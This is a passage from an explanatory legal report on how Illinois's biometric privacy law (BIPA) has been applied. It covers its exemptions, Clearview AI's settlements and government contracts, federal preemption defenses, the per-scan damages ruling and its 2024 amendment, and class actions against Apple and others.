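Gunnar Optiks, a California company that sells glasses meant to relieve eye strain, has relied on both clauses. Its "virtual try on" feature scanned shoppers' faces through their own cameras. In the first lawsuit, a trial judge dismissed the claims over prescription glasses but kept those over non-prescription ones (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Privacy Law Doesn’t Include Nonprescription Eyewear* (2024) reported that the appellate court let the non-prescription claims go ahead because someone trying on sunglasses from home is not a patient in a health care setting.

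In a second lawsuit, this time in federal court, Gunnar relied on the HIPAA clause instead and won a dismissal. The Seventh Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 10, 2026, in a decision published on FindLaw as *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*. Easterbrook, who wrote this opinion too, doubted that a court could accept at the outset that the glasses relieve eye strain. Even if they do, he wrote, Gunnar collected the scans to show customers how the glasses would look, which seems "aesthetic, not medical". He also read the word "under" in the HIPAA clause to imply that a company must comply with HIPAA to qualify for the exclusion.

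The ruling did not permanently settle any of these points. Gunnar may still produce evidence that its scans improved the fit of prescription glasses, which would strengthen its claim to the exclusion.

### Contractors working for the state or a city

BIPA does not apply to a contractor, subcontractor or agent of a state agency or local government "when working for" that body. The clause extends the government's exemption to the companies it hires. Without it, an agency free to scan its own staff could lose that freedom by outsourcing the work. Courts have had to decide whether "when" refers to a period of time or to a type of work.

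The first interpretation exempts a company for everything it does while it holds any government contract. A Cook County trial judge adopted this reading in 2023. Other judges required a connection between the scan and the public work, as an appellate panel had done in *Enriquez v. Navy Pier* (2022). A public authority owned Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, and had contracted with a private company to run it and employ its staff. The panel held that the company's fingerprint clock was exempt because hiring and managing those workers was part of the contract.

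The government contractor exemption came up again in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services*, decided on April 28, 2026. Cornerstone, which serves people with disabilities, got between 60% and 73% of its revenue from a state agency. A former employee, Tiara Thomas, sued over its fingerprint clock and its sharing of the data with a payroll company. According to Perkins Coie's *BIPA’s Government Contractor Exemption*, the appellate court ruled that a contractor with private clients can still claim the exemption, but only for violations within the scope of its government work.

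Cornerstone objected that exempting only some of a company's operations would be unworkable. According to Crowell's *Government Contractors, Take Note* (2026), the court replied that a contractor could separate its workforce or get consent. The judges did not decide whether Cornerstone's clock was exempt, and sent the case back to the trial court.

The case against the Union Pacific railroad tested the broader reading on a larger scale. From 2013 to 2021 the railroad scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at the gates of its Illinois freight terminals. It claimed exemption because it held public contracts throughout those years to run commuter trains and improve railroad crossings and bridges. In *Payton v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2025), Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument. One contract covered a single crossing in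 Steeleville, more than 300 miles from the Chicago terminals, and Alonso thought it absurd that this contract could exempt the railroad's gates for six months.

Alonso left open whether Union Pacific was exempt as a subcontractor for federal agencies, which owned some of the freight that passed through the terminals. BIPA's contractor clause refers only to contractors of a "State agency or local unit of government", so the railroad would first have to persuade a court that the exemption covers federal work.

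In October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let the railroad appeal immediately because a ruling in its favor would have ended the case. Law360 covered the Seventh Circuit hearing in *7th Circ. Skeptical Of UP's Temporal BIPA Contractor Argument*. On October 1, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that potentially thousands of drivers could go ahead with the suit, so the appeals court had evidently also rejected the railroad's reading of the exemption.

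The act's remaining exceptions are narrow. One prevents it from conflicting with the Illinois licensing law for private detectives, security companies, fingerprint vendors and locksmiths. Another leaves unchanged the rules on obtaining biometric data for a lawsuit and using it as evidence. BIPA therefore doesn't keep an unlawfully collected scan out of court, as Maine's law on police face searches does.

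### One fingerprint clock, four employers

Suppose four Illinois employers buy the same model of fingerprint clock, and each uses it to record the hours of 200 workers without asking for their consent. The fourth, a cleaning company, has 120 workers who clean only city buildings under a city contract and 80 who clean only private offices.

| Employer | Exempt? | What its workers could claim for the missing consent |
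|---|---|---|
| Warehouse company | No | $200,000 if it was negligent, $1 million if it was reckless |
| Bank | Yes, as an institution | Nothing |
| Private university with student loans | Probably, as an institution | Probably nothing |
| Cleaning company | Only for the 120 workers on the city contract | $80,000 if it was negligent, $400,000 if it was reckless |

The bank is exempt even though clocking in has nothing to do with banking, because the act does not apply to it "in any manner". The university's exemption is a little less certain. Courts decided the exam cases based on whether the university was a financial institution rather than on what it scanned, and the same reasoning covers a staff clock. But a worker could cite the limit in *Cisneros* to argue that a university is a financial institution only to the extent that it lends. A public university would not face this argument,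 because it is exempt as a government agency.

The warehouse could owe more than the table shows. If it sent the fingerprints to a payroll company without consent, as Thomas accused Cornerstone of doing, each worker could have a separate claim for that. The clock's manufacturer might also be liable if it stored the prints on its own servers. The bank's exemption would probably not protect the manufacturer, because under *Cisneros* a vendor is exempt for authenticating customers in financial transactions, and a teller starting a shift is not a customer.

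The exemption is hardest for the cleaning company to apply. If a worker cleans a library in the morning and a law firm in the afternoon, the company must work out which client's work each scan belonged to. Having all 200 workers sign a release would be easier, and the limits of the exemption would then hardly matter.

### Whether an exemption has drawn deployments

In all of these cases, the company or university raised the exemption as a defense after it had already scanned people. Gunnar first claimed that its shoppers were patients and, when that failed, that their scans were for treatment. Nuance does not seem to have raised the financial exemption at the start of its case. A company that had launched a product because of an exemption would probably have cited it sooner and stuck to it.

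Illinois universities bought exam software when campuses closed in 2020, as did universities in states with no biometric law. Courts did not rule the Illinois universities exempt until 2022, which suggests that the exemption did not prompt the purchases. John Hancock was using voiceprints by 2019, seven years before an appeals court exempted its vendor.

Court records are a biased sample. A bank that installed face scanners on legal advice that BIPA did not apply would be a poor target for a lawsuit, so it would rarely appear in a published opinion. Sales records from companies that sell fingerprint time clocks would be better evidence. If their Illinois sales after 2019 fell among warehouses but held steady among banks, while sales to both held steady in Indiana, the exemption would have preserved a use that the act discouraged in other industries.

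The exemption for banks does not displace workplace scanning, because a warehouse cannot send its workers to clock in at a bank. Voice checks are easier to move, since a company can hire any vendor to do them. But *Cisneros* removes most of the incentive to move them, because a retailer that hired Nuance would not gain Nuance's exemption for its own customers. If Union Pacific had won, the contractor clause would have created a strong incentive, because any company could have protected all its scanning in Illinois by keeping one small state contract.

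The financial exemption may still influence where vendors look for business. Pindrop's *Authentication Is Financial Infrastructure* presents the company's victory as recognition that authentication is no longer a "peripheral technology function". The piece is marketing and identifies no customer who bought the product because of the ruling, but it suggests that Pindrop sees the exemption as a selling point with banks. That could make voiceprints more common in banking than in other industries.

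Some companies operate in Illinois even though the act covers them. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld certification of a class of Amazon customers who had used the company's virtual try-on tool. The class numbers in the hundreds of thousands, according to Maatman and Zmick (2025) in *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*. But Amazon kept its doorbell face recognition out of the state that same year, when the try-on suit was already under way.

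Companies that aren't exempt can also reduce their legal risk by changing where the data is processed or stored. Amazon won its part of the John Hancock case because its servers were in Virginia and it had done nothing in Illinois. In August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held that Samsung did not collect or possess face data that its photo app created and stored on users' phones. Keeping the data on the phone probably protects users better than a consent form would. Processing it in another state doesn't protect them, but any company that can choose its data centers can do it, whatever its industry.

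## Clearview AI and the customers its settlements allow

Clearview AI, a small New York company, responded to BIPA by changing its customers. It sells what it calls "a search engine for faces". According to *In re Clearview AI*, a Seventh Circuit opinion (Hamilton, 2026), the company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, into its own database. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back the other pictures of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion. The database held about 3 billion images in early 2020 and now holds more than 70 billion, according to Biometric Update.

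### Who searched before the lawsuits

The New York Times revealed the company's work in January 2020. A month later, BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview's client logs, which listed 2,228 organizations that had opened an account and run at least one search. They had run nearly 500,000 searches in total, and most of the organizations were on free trials.

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had just said the product was "strictly for law enforcement", but the logs included more than 200 companies. Macy's, a paying customer, had run more than 6,000 searches and Kohl's more than 2,000. The logs also listed more than 1,900 for Bank of America, which denied ever having been a client. BuzzFeed News published totals for only a minority of the companies, and these add up to about 11,000, or roughly 2% of all searches. The private share was probably still small, because Macy's and Kohl's were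 among the heaviest private users.

Most of the paying customers were state and local police. Chicago's police had paid $49,875 to give 30 users access and tried Clearview when a search of their own mugshots found nothing. New York City police had run more than 11,000 searches without a contract, more than any other organization. The Illinois secretary of state's office came second with nearly 9,000, and ICE agents had run more than 8,000.

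### The retreat to government customers

David Mutnick, an Illinois resident, sued Clearview under BIPA in January 2020. That May, the company told the federal court that it was cancelling all accounts outside government and all accounts in Illinois, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition*. Later that month, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois affiliate and four other groups sued in state court. Clearview had therefore given up its private customers before the suit that led to a ban on taking them back.

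The retreat also had a legal purpose. In *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, Clearview AI argued that it was now exempt from BIPA as a government contractor. But the contractor clause mentions only state agencies and local governments, and Clearview also had federal customers. The company also scans faces before any agency has asked about them, so a court might doubt that it is "working for" an agency when it does so. The case settled before any court ruled on the merits.

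Clearview also claimed a First Amendment right to collect and analyze public online photographs. It argued that BIPA restricts speech based on its content and so must pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson rejected this defense on August 27, 2021. She accepted that making faceprints involves some protected expression. But according to Law Street Media's *Judge: Clearview AI Cannot Use First Amendment as Defense*, she found that BIPA's exemptions favor no particular viewpoint, so she applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important government interest without burdening speech more than necessary. BIPA passed because Clearview could stay in business if it got Illinois residents' consent.

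Clearview had complained that the law would damage its business model. Meyerson replied that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints", a passage quoted by the EFF, which had filed a brief supporting the ACLU. A federal judge reached the same result in the class action in February 2022. Both rulings only let the suits continue. But a company that scrapes strangers' photos can hardly ask them all for consent, so losing the First Amendment defense made the government exemption much more valuable to Clearview.

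### What the 2022 settlement forbids

The parties settled in May 2022, and Clearview admitted no liability. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) contains two bans. The permanent one applies nationwide and forbids Clearview to give private companies or individuals access to its database, paid or free, unless the access complies with BIPA's consent rules or fits one of the act's exemptions, which include one for banks.

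The other ban lasts five years, from the date of the order, May 11, 2022, to May 11, 2027. Until then Clearview may not serve Illinois state or local agencies, or any private entity in Illinois, even one that BIPA exempts. The order still allows Clearview to sell to federal agencies and other states' governments.

| Possible customer | Until May 11, 2027 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Department store in Ohio | No | No |
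| Bank in Ohio | Possibly, under BIPA's bank exemption | Possibly |
| Bank in Chicago | No | Possibly |
| Chicago police | No | Yes, unless another law forbids it |
| Milwaukee police | Yes | Yes |
| ICE agents in Chicago | Yes | Yes |

The temporary ban covered government agencies, which BIPA exempts. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the Illinois police chiefs' association, pointed out in ASIS's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business* that for that reason the ACLU could not have won the ban by suing Illinois. Suing Clearview instead got around the exemption for five years.

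Other terms were weaker. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* required Clearview to delete its old face data but let it recreate the data while operating under a BIPA exemption, which both sides acknowledged it would do or had already done. Illinois residents can submit a photo to block themselves from search results, but Clearview has to maintain its filter for pictures taken in Illinois for only five years. Even the permanent ban can lapse if state or federal law changes to let Clearview sell to private buyers, so Congress could reopen the private market nationwide by overriding BIPA.

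Clearview said in a press release, reposted in Jotup's *Clearview AI Settles ACLU Illinois Lawsuit Confirming Continuity of Business*, that the settlement "does not change" its existing business with government agencies. That was accurate, since the company had dropped its other customers two years earlier. The settlement mainly kept it from selling to them again.

### Government sales before and after

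Federal agencies were buying from Clearview well before the settlement. ICE began a paid pilot in June 2019 and placed a $224,000 order in August 2020, according to The Verge's *ICE just signed a contract with facial recognition company Clearview AI*. The class action lawyers wrote in a memo quoted by Biometric Update that Clearview's government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". In February 2025, Biometric Update reported that the company had struggled for four years to win federal business. It had $16 million in annual recurring revenue but was not yet profitable. Its new co-chief executive, Hal Lambert, a Republican fundraiser, said he would help it seek work from the Trump administration.

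Federal orders grew soon afterward. Poulson's *Clearview AI receives first direct contracts with U.S. Border Patrol* reports that two Border Patrol sectors bought licenses in 2025 for $45,000 in total, and that three earlier ICE contracts totaled more than $3 million. That September ICE signed a $9.2 million contract, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. ICE committed $3.75 million up front, almost a quarter of the annual revenue Clearview had reported earlier that year. In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year contract worth $225,000, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. These purchases are separate from the Mobile Fortify app.

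Police use also grew. Clearview claimed 600 law enforcement agencies as users in January 2020. Police had run one million searches by March 2023 and two million by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. That is about 67,000 a month between those dates, compared with roughly 14,000 a month over the previous three years. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 total included companies and foreign clients and the later totals came from Ton-That, but most of the growth in police searches seems to have come after the settlement. The database had also grown more than tenfold since early 2020, which made each search more likely to find someone. Clearview may still be gaining local customers. Thomason (2026) reported in *Harris County to consider AI facial recognition contract and flood mitigation funding* that commissioners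 in the Texas county that includes Houston would discuss a Clearview contract on November 19.

### A payout tied to Clearview's value

The ACLU's settlement paid nothing to the people in Clearview's database, whose claims were in a separate federal case that combined eleven proposed class actions in Chicago. The first settlement talks in that case failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, thought it could not pay even tens of millions of dollars.

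The parties then agreed that if Clearview went public, merged or was sold, it would pay the class the value of a 23% stake in the company. Otherwise, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the class's claim to an investor or, until September 30, 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. At a January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $52 million. The cash alternative looks much smaller, at about $7 million if revenue had stayed at $16 million a year from approval in March 2025 to the deadline. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each of any payout, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

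*Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025), a law review comment, criticized this kind of deal for "transforming victims into shareholders". Two class members who objected to the settlement used its argument on appeal. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, said the deal in effect made people endorse the activity they had sued over. Since Clearview sold only to governments, its value would have risen mainly through more government business. Ordinary class members would have had almost no incentive to want that business, because another police contract would barely change the value of their tiny shares. The incentive would have been stronger for the class's lawyers, who would be paid only when the class was, and for the settlement master, who had a duty to get the class a good price.

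On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the settlement's approval, but for a different reason. Hamilton wrote that the objection to victims becoming shareholders depended on untested privacy claims, and that the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The class's stake was uncertain, but the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy, which could have left the class with almost nothing. He also thought a settlement could be fair without an injunction, because Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model without a trial.

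The court objected to how the class had divided the money. Every class representative who approved the deal belonged to one of the four favored state groups, so nobody had bargained solely for the people who would get one share. All eight original representatives had refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others, which the court called a potential "red flag".

The ruling revives the class's claims. The parties can negotiate again, with a separate representative and lawyer for the nationwide group, or go to trial. A new settlement could differ from the old one and limit Clearview's business, though the company has little reason to offer such limits. If the parties agree on a similar deal, the trial judge must examine Clearview's revenue directly. The 2022 bans remain in force either way.

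### Clearview's case for police use

Clearview argues that its searches identify both criminals and victims. Identifying victims is the stronger part of its case, because an abused child is unlikely to appear in a database of mugshots. ICE used its first pilot to investigate child exploitation. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person cases. The trial judge in the class action also noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused.

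Objections to Clearview concern control over its use as much as its accuracy. After Raleigh, North Carolina, suspended use of Clearview in February 2020, some of its officers kept using it through free trials. The 2022 order bars access for government employees acting outside their official capacity, but an officer who uses a trial account on a real case could argue that the ban does not apply. The purposes for which agencies use Clearview can also widen. ICE's 2025 contract covers assaults on officers as well as child exploitation, and 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* connected the new purpose to people who clash with agents during deportation operations. House Democrats have since questioned Clearview and 11 other Homeland Security contractors about their safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions*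 (2026).

### Displacement or an existing market

The restriction on Clearview seems mostly to have left its existing government market alone. Police were already its main paying customers in 2020, and ICE was paying too. If the lost private business had moved to government, government sales should have risen soon after May 2020, but federal sales were weak until 2025. They then grew under a new administration that wanted more immigration enforcement. ICE's contracts also do not replace the searches Macy's stopped running, because Macy's and ICE were looking for different people.

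Clearview gave up its private customers to fit an exemption in BIPA, which left it with only governments to sell its database to. That gave it a reason to pursue them harder, though it might have done so anyway. Hamilton noted that when other new privacy laws required it, including those in California and Virginia, Clearview offered people an opt-out or stopped doing business in the state.

The police totals could include some displaced searches. A store that once ran its own searches for thieves can give its video to local police, who may run the search on Clearview. A Chicago detective can ask a federal agent to run a search. Clearview logs its customers' searches, but it has not published them by agency since the 2020 leak, and the logs would not show who supplied each photo.

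Illinois agencies will provide a better test after the ban ends on May 11, 2027. They ran more than 10,000 searches before Clearview cut them off, and BIPA will not stop them from returning. If they buy licenses again, the ban will have paused their use without ending the demand. If they don't, they either found another way to search or no longer needed Clearview, and their requests to federal agencies during the ban would help show which.

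## Federal preemption and amendment of the Illinois law

BIPA pushed Clearview out of the private market and helped keep Amazon's doorbell feature out of Illinois because a lawsuit under the act can cost so much. Companies have tried to reduce that cost by arguing in court that federal law overrides the act and by asking the legislature to lower damages. Congress has never passed a law aimed at BIPA, so the federal defenses all rely on older statutes written for other purposes. Defenses based on labor law have been the most successful.

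### Union workers lose their day in court

BIPA lets a person's "legally authorized representative" receive the notice and sign the release. Southwest and United, which had workers clock in by fingerprint, argued that a union is such a representative. Justia's *Miller v. Southwest Airlines Co* (2019) summarizes the airlines' position that the unions had consented to the clocks, either openly or perhaps through a management-rights clause, the part of a union contract that leaves many workplace decisions to the employer.

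The Railway Labor Act, which covers airlines as well as railroads, sends disputes about the meaning of a union contract to an arbitration panel called an adjustment board. In *Jennifer Miller v. Southwest Airlines*, the Seventh Circuit held that the workers' claims belonged before such a board (Easterbrook, 2019). The court left the board to decide whether the unions had consented. A federal judge dismissed a separate BIPA suit by Southwest's ramp supervisors for the same reason, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

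Most other private-sector unions come under the Labor Management Relations Act. Section 301 of that act preempts state claims that depend on interpreting a union contract. In *Fernandez v. Kerry* (2021), former employees of the food company Kerry argued that the airline ruling did not apply to them because the railway act was "more preemptive" than section 301 (Nixon Peabody, 2021). The Seventh Circuit treated the two acts as parallel. Under either, workers cannot bypass their union and bargain directly with their employer about how to clock in and out.

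Those rulings did not bind the Illinois courts, so union members could still seek a different result there. William Walton, who had clocked in at Roosevelt University in Chicago by scanning his hand, said he had never signed a release (Justia, *Walton v. Roosevelt University*). On March 23, 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that section 301 preempted his claims too. Illinois Lawyer Now (2023) called the decision a rare win for employers and noted that the holding applies where the contract contains a broad management-rights clause.

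A union member can still take the complaint to arbitration, but the union usually decides whether to pursue it. Contracts often allow only days or weeks to file a grievance, while BIPA allows five years to sue. The worker would lose if the arbitrator found that the union had consented, and otherwise still might not get BIPA's $1,000, since arbitrators mainly enforce contracts. The Chicago Bar Association's *Preemption Under Federal Labor Law Could Restrict Unionized Plaintiffs’ BIPA Rights* (2020) warned that the airline ruling might completely prevent some employees from asserting their rights under the act, and criticized the court for not considering the wider effects.

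There is a good argument for the rulings, since workers share the same time clocks and a union that bargains for everyone may get better terms than a worker handed a form on the first day. Their weak point is relying on the management-rights clause. A general clause, perhaps written before the employer owned a scanner, gives workers none of the information that BIPA requires.

### The railroads' defenses fail

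Railroads tried to use transport law in the same way. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads in North America, ran four Illinois yards where trucks and trains exchange containers. On a truck driver's first visit, a clerk registered the driver and scanned their fingerprints. On later visits, the driver entered a number at a kiosk and touched a scanner. Richard Rogers, who drove for another company, sued BNSF in 2019 because nobody had asked for his written consent.

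In *Rogers v. BNSF Railway Company*, Kennelly rejected three federal defenses that October and again in 2022, after the parties had gathered evidence.

The Federal Railroad Safety Act preempts a state law only if federal rules substantially cover the same subject. BNSF pointed to rules requiring secure yards for hazardous cargo and to a voluntary customs program that mentions biometric identification. Judge Kennelly found that neither addressed how a railroad must collect or store fingerprints. BNSF had also switched off its fingerprint scanners by then, which suggested that federal rules did not require them.

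A 1995 statute gives a federal board exclusive power over rail transportation, and it preempts state laws that unreasonably interfere with railroads. BNSF argued that consent forms and a three-year limit on keeping records would significantly burden a company of its size. The judge thought a large railroad might find such changes easier than a small one, and noted that BNSF had offered no evidence of the cost.

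The third statute, from 1994, bars state laws related to the prices, routes or services of trucking companies, using wording from the 1978 airline law. BNSF said complying with BIPA would force its staff to check drivers by hand. But it already let some drivers in through a phone app that did not violate BIPA, and another major railroad had tried asking drivers for consent.

Judge Alonso had reached the same result on railroad law in *Fluery v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (N.D. Ill. 2021). That year, a federal judge in Chicago also ruled that federal blood-safety rules did not excuse a plasma company from getting donors' consent for finger scans.

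In October 2022 a jury found that BNSF had violated BIPA recklessly or intentionally 45,600 times, once for each driver, and the court awarded $5,000 for each violation, or $228 million. The case was the first BIPA class action to reach a verdict. Kennelly later threw out the award because a jury should have decided the amount. According to Law360's *Rogers v. BNSF Railway Company*, the railroad settled for $75 million in 2024, about $1,600 a driver before legal fees.

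### A state law defense that would have covered every employee

The broadest defense was based on Illinois's own workers' compensation law, which lets injured employees collect benefits without proving fault and in return bars most lawsuits against their employers. Symphony Bronzeville Park, a Chicago nursing home, argued that this bar covered a suit by Marquita McDonald, who had scanned her fingerprint to clock in. If Symphony had won, almost no employee could have sued an employer for BIPA damages.

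Lower courts had already rejected the argument that workers' compensation law preempts BIPA claims when a Cook County judge sent the question to the appellate court in 2019, according to the Chicago Bar Association's *The Power of Preemption in BIPA Cases* (2019). The Illinois Supreme Court also rejected it in *McDonald v. Symphony Bronzeville Park* (2022), reasoning that the compensation system covers physical and psychological injuries that affect a person's ability to work, and that losing control over a fingerprint is a different kind of harm.

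The same legislature passed both laws, so the court only had to decide how they interact, though lawyers often call this a preemption case. Illinois legislators could have changed the result in either direction with an ordinary bill, but they cannot restore the union members' lawsuits that way because federal law blocks those suits.

### A carve-out by type of worker

The labor statutes protect collective bargaining and do not regulate fingerprinting, so they override BIPA only where a court would have to interpret a union contract. This preemption is narrow, but it makes a person's right to sue depend on who employs them and whether they have a union, even when the scanner is the same.

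| Person scanned without consent | Defense | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|---|
| Unionized airline or railroad worker | Railway Labor Act | Adjustment board |
| Other private-sector worker whose union contract has a broad management-rights clause | Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act | Grievance and arbitration |
| Worker without a union | Illinois workers' compensation law, rejected | Court |
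| Truck driver visiting another company's rail yard | Railroad and trucking statutes, rejected | Court |
| Child under 13 using an online service | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, accepted by a federal court in 2022 | No BIPA claim; federal and state officials can enforce the children's law |

At a BNSF gate, a visiting driver could sue, while a unionized BNSF employee who used the same scanner would probably have had to take the claim to an adjustment board.

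This carve-out is unlikely to draw fingerprint clocks to unionized workplaces, because few employers would accept a union just to avoid a consent form. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in 2024, though the share in Illinois is somewhat higher. The carve-out more likely gives companies that already have a union less reason to ask their workers for consent.

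### When every scan counted

Preemption removed some plaintiffs but did not change the size of each remaining claim. In 2023 the potential size grew greatly. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, used her fingerprint to access her pay stubs and the restaurant's computers. She sued in 2018. White Castle argued that her claim arose at her first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008, which would have made her suit too late.

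The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). The majority held that a company must have consent each time it collects or discloses a fingerprint, so a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission. The ruling allowed Cothron's suit to proceed, but it also multiplied the possible damages. Jaworski and Herman (2023) reported in *Each Scan an Accrual* that the vote was 4 to 3 and that White Castle estimated its potential liability at up to $17 billion.

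A worker who clocks in and out once a day, 250 days a year, for five years makes 2,500 scans. The table shows the most that one such worker, and 200 of them at one warehouse, could claim for missing consent before and after the legislature changed the rule in 2024.

| Rule | One worker | 200 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan counts, $1,000 for negligence | $2.5 million | $500 million |
| Every scan counts, $5,000 for recklessness | $12.5 million | $2.5 billion |
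| One recovery per person, $1,000 for negligence | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| One recovery per person, $5,000 for recklessness | $5,000 | $1 million |

Courts were unlikely to award the larger sums. The majority in *Cothron* said that damages under the act appeared to be discretionary, saw no sign in the act that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses, and suggested that the legislature address the problem. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its estimate. The per-scan rule mattered mostly in negotiations, where a defendant had to weigh a small chance of a ruinous award.

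### The 2024 amendment and pending suits

The legislature passed an amendment in May 2024, and Governor Pritzker signed it that August. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which the person can get "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient, but collection and disclosure remain separate violations.

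The amendment did not say whether it applied to pending suits. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*, trace three federal cases on the question. In one, truck driver Reginald Clay sued Union Pacific over fingerprint scans at its facilities. Mondaq put his scans at 1,500, so at $5,000 each he could have sought $7.5 million. In another, the trial judge thought per-scan damages could put the employer, Universal Intermodal Services, out of business. In the third, the judge first applied the amendment to the pending case, then changed her mind four months later. All three trial courts ultimately held that the amendment covered only new suits.

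The Seventh Circuit reversed them on April 1, 2026. Under Illinois law, a change in remedies usually applies to pending cases, while a change in rights and duties does not. The legislature had rewritten only the section on damages, not the consent rules. Chief Judge Michael Brennan's opinion also relied on courts' discretion over damages, which *Cothron* had described. Sidley explains that because a court could already have awarded plaintiffs nothing, they had no guaranteed sum to lose. One judge had remarked at the February hearing that "billions of dollars of consequences" depended on how the court labeled the change, according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

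The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not the state's own courts. Thompson Coburn, a law firm, noted that no Illinois appellate court had ruled on the question, and several state trial courts had ruled the opposite way. The decision may also send more suits to state court. A federal court can usually hear a single plaintiff's state-law claim only if it is worth more than $75,000, and a class action only if the total exceeds $5 million. Few claims by one worker now reach $75,000, and 200 workers together cannot reach $5 million. Plaintiffs with older claims therefore have a reason to sue in state court, where per-scan damages might survive, and increasingly they have to.

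### Suits and settlements since the change

Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts thought the April ruling would lower settlement values even though it came from a federal court. Sidley wrote in April that plaintiffs were still filing BIPA claims frequently. Without a count of suits filed since then, it is hard to tell whether lawyers have begun turning away workers from small companies, where the amendment cut the possible award most.

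Existing cases have continued. Universal Intermodal's case went back to its trial judge, who let the plaintiff sue on behalf of the company's workers, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*.

The amendment matters much less to companies with millions of customers, because damages counted per person can still be enormous. In January 2026 a Cook County judge certified a class of users of Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, put the number of Illinois users at 2.6 to 3.9 million. At $1,000 each, Apple's exposure would be $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion, even with every user counted only once.

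### Apple Photos

A second suit against Apple concerns the iPhone's Photos app, which groups pictures by the people in them. Its software finds the faces in each picture, crops them and turns them into strings of numbers that the plaintiffs call faceprints. On June 5, 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court for southern Illinois certified three classes of users. Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) reported that they might include up to 6.5 million people. Techlicious gave Apple's maximum exposure as $32.5 billion, which is $5,000 per person. The Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal against the certification, according to Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026).

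On September 30, Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's attempt to end the case before trial. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that nobody disputes that Apple published no retention policy for the feature and asked no Illinois user for written consent. Apple says it does not collect or possess biometric data, and it argued that it could not control faceprints that it stores on its servers in encrypted form and cannot read. The judge disagreed, reasoning that Apple's ability to lock, move or delete the data gave it control.

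The judge also refused to find Apple liable without a trial. A jury may have to decide whether the numbers amount to a scan of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices. She removed the claims based only on cropped pictures, along with the class that depended on them, so the case may end up covering fewer than 6.5 million people.

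Samsung's victory a month earlier helps put the order in context. That case concerned face data that stayed on users' phones, whereas Apple copies faceprints between a person's devices through its servers. Companies that want to offer face grouping in Illinois without asking for consent therefore have a strong reason to keep the data on the phone, however courts count damages.

### Products withheld from Illinois, and products changed

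Companies were withholding products from Illinois before any of the rulings on damages. In 2018 Sony declined to sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognizes its owners' faces, in the state. That year Google released a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits, but not in Illinois or Texas. In May 2022 Meta switched off some face filters in the same two states. It denied that the filters used facial recognition and said it planned to bring them back for users who opted in.

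All three decisions came before *Cothron*, so the fear of per-scan damages cannot fully explain them. In 2025, more than a year after the amendment, Amazon decided to keep face recognition on Ring doorbells out of Illinois. Charfoos and colleagues predict that the limit on damages may lead businesses to reverse such decisions, but no company appears to have announced a reversal. Consumer products reach many people, each of whom may have a claim, and the amendment did little to reduce that risk.

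Employers and railroads had more to gain from the amendment, but they also had cheaper ways to comply. Union Pacific had begun adding notice and consent forms for truck drivers by 2021, which let it keep its system. BNSF turned off its scanners for what the court called various reasons, so BIPA may have been only one of them. Neither change moved the scanning to another operator. Sony's robot dog, which the company withheld from Illinois, is also a poor example of displacement because Sony was already selling it in Indiana.

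### Was the amendment too generous to companies?

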